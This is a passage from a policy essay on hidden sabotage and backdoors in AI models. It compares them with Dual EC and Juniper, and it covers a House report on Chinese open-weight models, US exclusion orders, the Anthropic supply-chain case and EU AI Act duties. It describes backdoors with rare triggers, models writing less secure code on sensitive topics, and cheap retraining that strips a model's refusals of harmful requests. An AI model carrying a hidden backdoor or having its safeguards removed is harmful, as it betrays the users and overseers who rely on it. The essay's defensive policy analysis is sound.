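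Nobody has published an attack that breaks the full version of either cipher, so the committee may have turned down two sound designs because of their origin. (A different ISO committee accepted both for radio tags later that year.) But the delegates had no way to test whether the NSA secretly knew of a weakness, and its conduct over Dual EC was evidence about its intentions. Device makers also had alternatives. Google had planned to use Speck to encrypt data on cheap Android phones, but its engineers designed a replacement within months. NIST held an open competition for lightweight ciphers and chose Ascon in 2023.

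### Congress's questions about Juniper

In January 2016, a month after Juniper disclosed the unauthorised code in its VPN devices, the House Oversight Committee asked two dozen federal agencies whether they used the affected software and what they had done about it. Asking this was a sensible way to limit the damage, but it did not explain how the backdoor had come about.

In June 2020 Senator Ron Wyden and more than a dozen other members of Congress asked Juniper what its own investigation had found. The company answered that it had added Dual EC at the request of a customer it would not name, and blamed the later tampering on an unnamed foreign government. According to Wyden's office, the NSA told his staff in 2018 about a "lessons learned" report on the affair, but later could not find it. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that the customer was the Pentagon and that investigators had linked the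 intruders to China.

If Bloomberg is right, an American agency designed the algorithm, another had a supplier install it, and a foreign intruder took it over. Congress had far more authority than any customer to investigate, but nine years after the intrusion it still had not obtained a full public account. An investigation of an AI company might go better if the law required the company to keep records of how it trains its models and produce them on request.

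### Chinese models in American products

On 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*. They compare Chinese open-weight models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment. A House committee warned against that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because developers can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

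Their three case studies support this. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), by the small news outlet Bot Mutiny, describes them. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and another model summarises some 250,000 cases and calls. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its programming tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot AI, and the public found out only when an independent developer recognised it. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 to run them. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one that was part of a larger system might take six months.

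The committees also found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year. In the latest independent ranking they consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Airbnb and DoorDash had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a contract with one. Officials find this use hard to track partly because downloading free weights leaves no invoice.

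In their fifth finding, the most relevant to sabotage, the committees warn that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." The work on backdoors with rare triggers shows that this is true of any model. As evidence, the committees cite independent researchers who, like CrowdStrike, found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. CrowdStrike considered deliberate sabotage unlikely in the model it tested.

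Other evidence in the report concerns misuse. Someone could retrain the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu for an estimated $4,400 so that it refused only 3% to 6% of harmful requests, down from about 95%. The chairmen also describe break-ins at South Korean banks by an attacker who reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These are reasons to worry about powerful open-weight models from any country, but they don't show that the developers hid anything from users. The report's classified annex may contain more evidence.

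The committees also rely on an advisory that the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on 8 September 2026 about the distillation of American models without their owners' permission. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice for water utilities, lists six accused companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). According to CyberScoop, the agencies regard distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. If the accusation is correct, it gives buyers a reason to doubt the companies' honesty but no evidence about whether their weights contain a backdoor.

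The chairmen make 12 recommendations, and *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones. They want the United States to develop competitive open-weight models, set a standard for recording where models come from, and introduce an AI bill of materials. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and ban them from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that agencies could apply for a narrow waiver from the federal ban.

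### Who is supposed to look for backdoors?

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI, NIST's centre for AI evaluation, to assess the risks of using adversaries' AI systems in the American economy, explicitly including backdoors and other malicious behaviour. It also encouraged American companies to release their own open-weight models.

CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models cover abilities, censorship and resistance to attack, but describe no search for hidden triggers. For such a search, CAISI could draw on the experience of NIST, which ran the tests for TrojAI and has worked for years with detectors and their false alarms. A published search would be useful even if it found nothing, provided CAISI listed the methods it used and the kinds of backdoor they could have missed. Without that list, buyers might mistake a good score for proof that the model is safe.

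A bill in Congress by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would write CAISI into law and have it certify independent auditors, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Large developers of advanced models would have to hire one of these auditors and give it sufficient access to company materials. With that access, an auditor could examine training records, for instance, which no one can reconstruct from the weights. But the auditor's main task would be to check whether the company follows its own published framework for managing risks. A foreign developer that posts its weights online might never let an auditor in. Separately, Obernolte's discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act*, calls for an official report on the security of model weights and open-source software.

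The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses sabotage more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change how they behave. Where appropriate, the supplier must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to *data poisoning* (tampering with the training data) and *model poisoning* (tampering with ready-made components such as a base model). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026.

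The duty falls on the supplier of the finished system, wherever the base model came from. A European firm that built a loan classifier on a downloaded model would therefore have to consider whether somebody had sabotaged the original. It is less clear what the firm could do about it. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves room for judgement, and a firm might reasonably scan the model, test it and record its ancestry without learning whether it contains a well-hidden backdoor. Article 15 also refers to unauthorised third parties, so it applies more clearly to an intruder than to a developer who sabotages its own model.

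Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and the computers they run on. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these companies asks them to plan for insiders as well as outside attackers. These precautions make it harder to sabotage a model without the company's knowledge, but they can't do much if the company itself is behind the sabotage, because it is the one applying them.

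### Bans on buying

American procurement law allows the government to exclude a supplier without proving that a product contains a backdoor. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 grew out of a 2017 order to remove the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software from government computers, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. An interagency council reviews public and secret information about a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. The Department of Homeland Security can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence services, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

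In October 2026 DHS published an order requiring civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, though agencies can request exceptions. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order also covers products other companies have developed using DeepSeek's models, but does not apply to national security systems. Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026) points out that these third-party products will be hard to track, as the case of Composer 2 illustrates.

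The government cited a risk to sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026). That risk is obvious when an official types a secret into DeepSeek's own app, because the text goes to the company's computers. It is much smaller when an agency runs the weights on computers that DeepSeek doesn't control, as Airbnb does by running Qwen on a service provider's computers in the United States. The remaining danger is hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code or leaking information through an AI agent with internet access.

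Congress has considered going further. Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would ban all foreign adversaries' AI models from federal systems. The bill had not passed when the House Select Committee on China published *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), in which Moolenaar welcomed the DeepSeek order. Bynum's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would tie some defence contracts to an AI bill of materials.

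The House Energy and Commerce Committee has approved the Open Source AI Leadership Act. According to Rep. Gabe Evans' *Open Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce*, the bill would have the Commerce Department support the use of American open models. The department would also assess the risks of adversaries' models, including the security of their supply chains, and publish its findings. Private buyers would still be free to decide for themselves which models to use, unlike under a ban.

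### A sabotage law and an American supplier

In 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, used two supply-chain laws against Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, defines supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. A hidden backdoor in a model's weights would fit this definition well. The other, a 2018 act, uses a similar list of verbs but refers to "any person" instead of an adversary and ends with the vaguer word "manipulate".

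The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic began because the company's contracts barred customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Department ordered its removal within 180 days. The Department did not accuse Anthropic of planting a backdoor, but an official memorandum mentioned the company's ability to alter the model's safeguards and weights, and raised the concern that the company might disable its software.

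Courts reached opposite results under the two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on the designation under section 3252. She found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation based on an "empty invocation of national security," according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary by the technology trade association CCIA. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

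The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that words such as "sabotage" limit the law to deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

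Henderson's reading is closer to what cryptographers mean by sabotage. A restriction that a supplier discloses isn't a backdoor, and neither is openly trained censorship, because the customer knows about both. Under the majority's reading, other buyers can't tell from a supply-chain label whether the government suspects hidden behaviour or merely dislikes a contract.

The majority did identify a real technical problem, though, which is that a buyer who has examined one version of a model knows little about the next. Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour anew in each version, and that the Department can't keep using systems "trapped in amber". Official updates can also deliver a back door, as Juniper's did when they carried the intruder's constant to its customers. The problem applies to every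 supplier that issues updates, so it is a better reason to check new versions before use than to exclude one company. According to Bot Mutiny, both cases could face years of appeals.

### Should buyers judge a model by where it comes from?

The best argument for excluding models by country is that backdoors are hard to detect. In *Andrew Lohn's Testimony Before House of Representatives Science, Space and Technology Subcommittees*, Lohn told Congress that there was no good way to know whether a downloaded model had a backdoor. If buyers can't tell by examining the model, they have to consider who made it and who can put pressure on the maker.

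Suppose a buyer believes one in 100 models from supplier A contains a backdoor, compared with one in 10,000 from supplier B. If a model from each supplier passes a scanner that misses half of all backdoors, the risk falls by about half for both, to roughly one in 200 and one in 20,000. A's model is still about 100 times as risky as B's. With a scanner this weak, the buyer's opinion of the suppliers matters far more than the scan.

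The argument depends on the buyer's initial estimates, which are hard to make. Nobody has publicly shown that any widely used model, Chinese or otherwise, carries a deliberate backdoor. Supporters of exclusion can answer that a government with legal power over a company could order it to plant one later, so a clean record is limited reassurance. It seems reasonable to exclude a supplier on these grounds from systems that run weapons or power grids, where a single failure could be disastrous. The case for exclusion is weaker for an app that summarises support calls.

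Past cases also give little reason to think that domestic products are safe. Dual EC came from an American agency, Crypto AG was based in neutral Switzerland, a trusted maintainer sabotaged xz, and an intruder changed Juniper's code. A rule about nationality stops none of these, nor does it stop an outsider from placing poisoned text on the web for any developer to collect as training data.

Such a rule is hard to enforce even against its intended target. If a company fine-tunes a Chinese model in California and gives it an English name, officials need reliable records of the original model to know that the rule applies. For this reason, the chairmen also recommend a provenance standard and a bill of materials.

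Common security standards would ask the same of every supplier. The table compares several measures by who the saboteur is.

| Measure | Developer in an excluded country | Developer in any other country | Insider at an honest developer | Intruder who changes the finished weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by country of origin | Keeps out models of known ancestry | No effect | No effect | No effect |
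| Bill of materials | Helps buyers find descendants, if suppliers tell the truth | Helps buyers find and replace affected products after a discovery | Same | Same |
| Signed weights | No protection | No protection | Little protection if the insider can sign | Exposes the change, unless it came before signing |
| Logged training with outside replay | Makes some sabotage harder, if the developer cooperates | Same | May expose unauthorised updates | Exposes weights that don't match the end of the log |
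| Published scans for backdoors | Catch careless sabotage | Same | Same | Same |

A ban is the only one of these measures that can keep out a well-hidden backdoor from a developer that refuses to cooperate, but it does nothing about the other saboteurs. A government could combine a ban with common standards for everyone else. Alternatively, it could accept models from any country if the developer let outsiders check the training. This would give Chinese developers a reason to be more open, but they would have to start keeping records before training began, and some of the most important techniques for checking training remain unproven on the largest models.

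Common standards can spread a weakness across many products, as Dual EC shows. NIST's certification rule effectively required suppliers to use the NSA's constants, and certifying laboratories missed serious bugs in products that used Dual EC. An AI standard could also spread a weakness if it required every developer to use one approved base model or one scanner. Governments would do better to require evidence that outsiders can check and let developers choose how to produce it. NIST's experience suggests that standards bodies should write the rules in public and explain any fixed choice that remains.

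### Objections to restricting open models

Defenders of open models can point out that published weights let outsiders look for sabotage. A customer who uses a closed model through a company's website has only black-box access and can't run many of the tests in the research literature. In cryptography, too, publishing a design seems to have helped experts find backdoors sooner. If restrictions on Chinese weights drove companies to closed American models, the companies would trust their supplier more but be less able to examine the model. Open American models would avoid this problem, which is presumably why the House chairmen put developing them first.

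The case for openness is weaker for AI models than for cryptography. Experts worked out how a backdoor in Dual EC could function by studying its short specification, but a language model has no such specification. The training data, the code and a record of the random choices made in training would be more useful for finding sabotage than the weights alone, but most open-weight developers keep these private.

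Companies use Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, so a broad ban would raise costs, especially for small firms. It could also reduce competition by concentrating the market on a few American base models, and sabotage in one of them would then reach more users. With several independent suppliers, buyers can compare models, or switch if they discover sabotage in one. However, foreign suppliers may not stay available. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, while Washington seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese technology companies.

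In 1996 an American judge ruled in Daniel Bernstein's case against export controls that encryption source code counts as speech. A ban on publishing model weights might face a similar challenge, although weights, unlike source code, are not written for people to read. A rule about what the government buys is easier to defend because it leaves everyone else free to publish and download weights.

A supplier may still fear that officials will use such a rule to punish criticism. The California court concluded that this had happened to Anthropic. The appeals court found that the Department had excluded the company because of the contract dispute, not because of its advocacy of AI regulation, which is protected speech. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about airing disputes with the Department. If so, the public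 could lose useful security information, because a supplier that fears being labelled a risk has less reason to disclose a model's restrictions or report an intrusion. Officials could reduce that fear by stating whether an exclusion is based on evidence of tampering, a foreign government's power over the supplier, or the terms of a contract.
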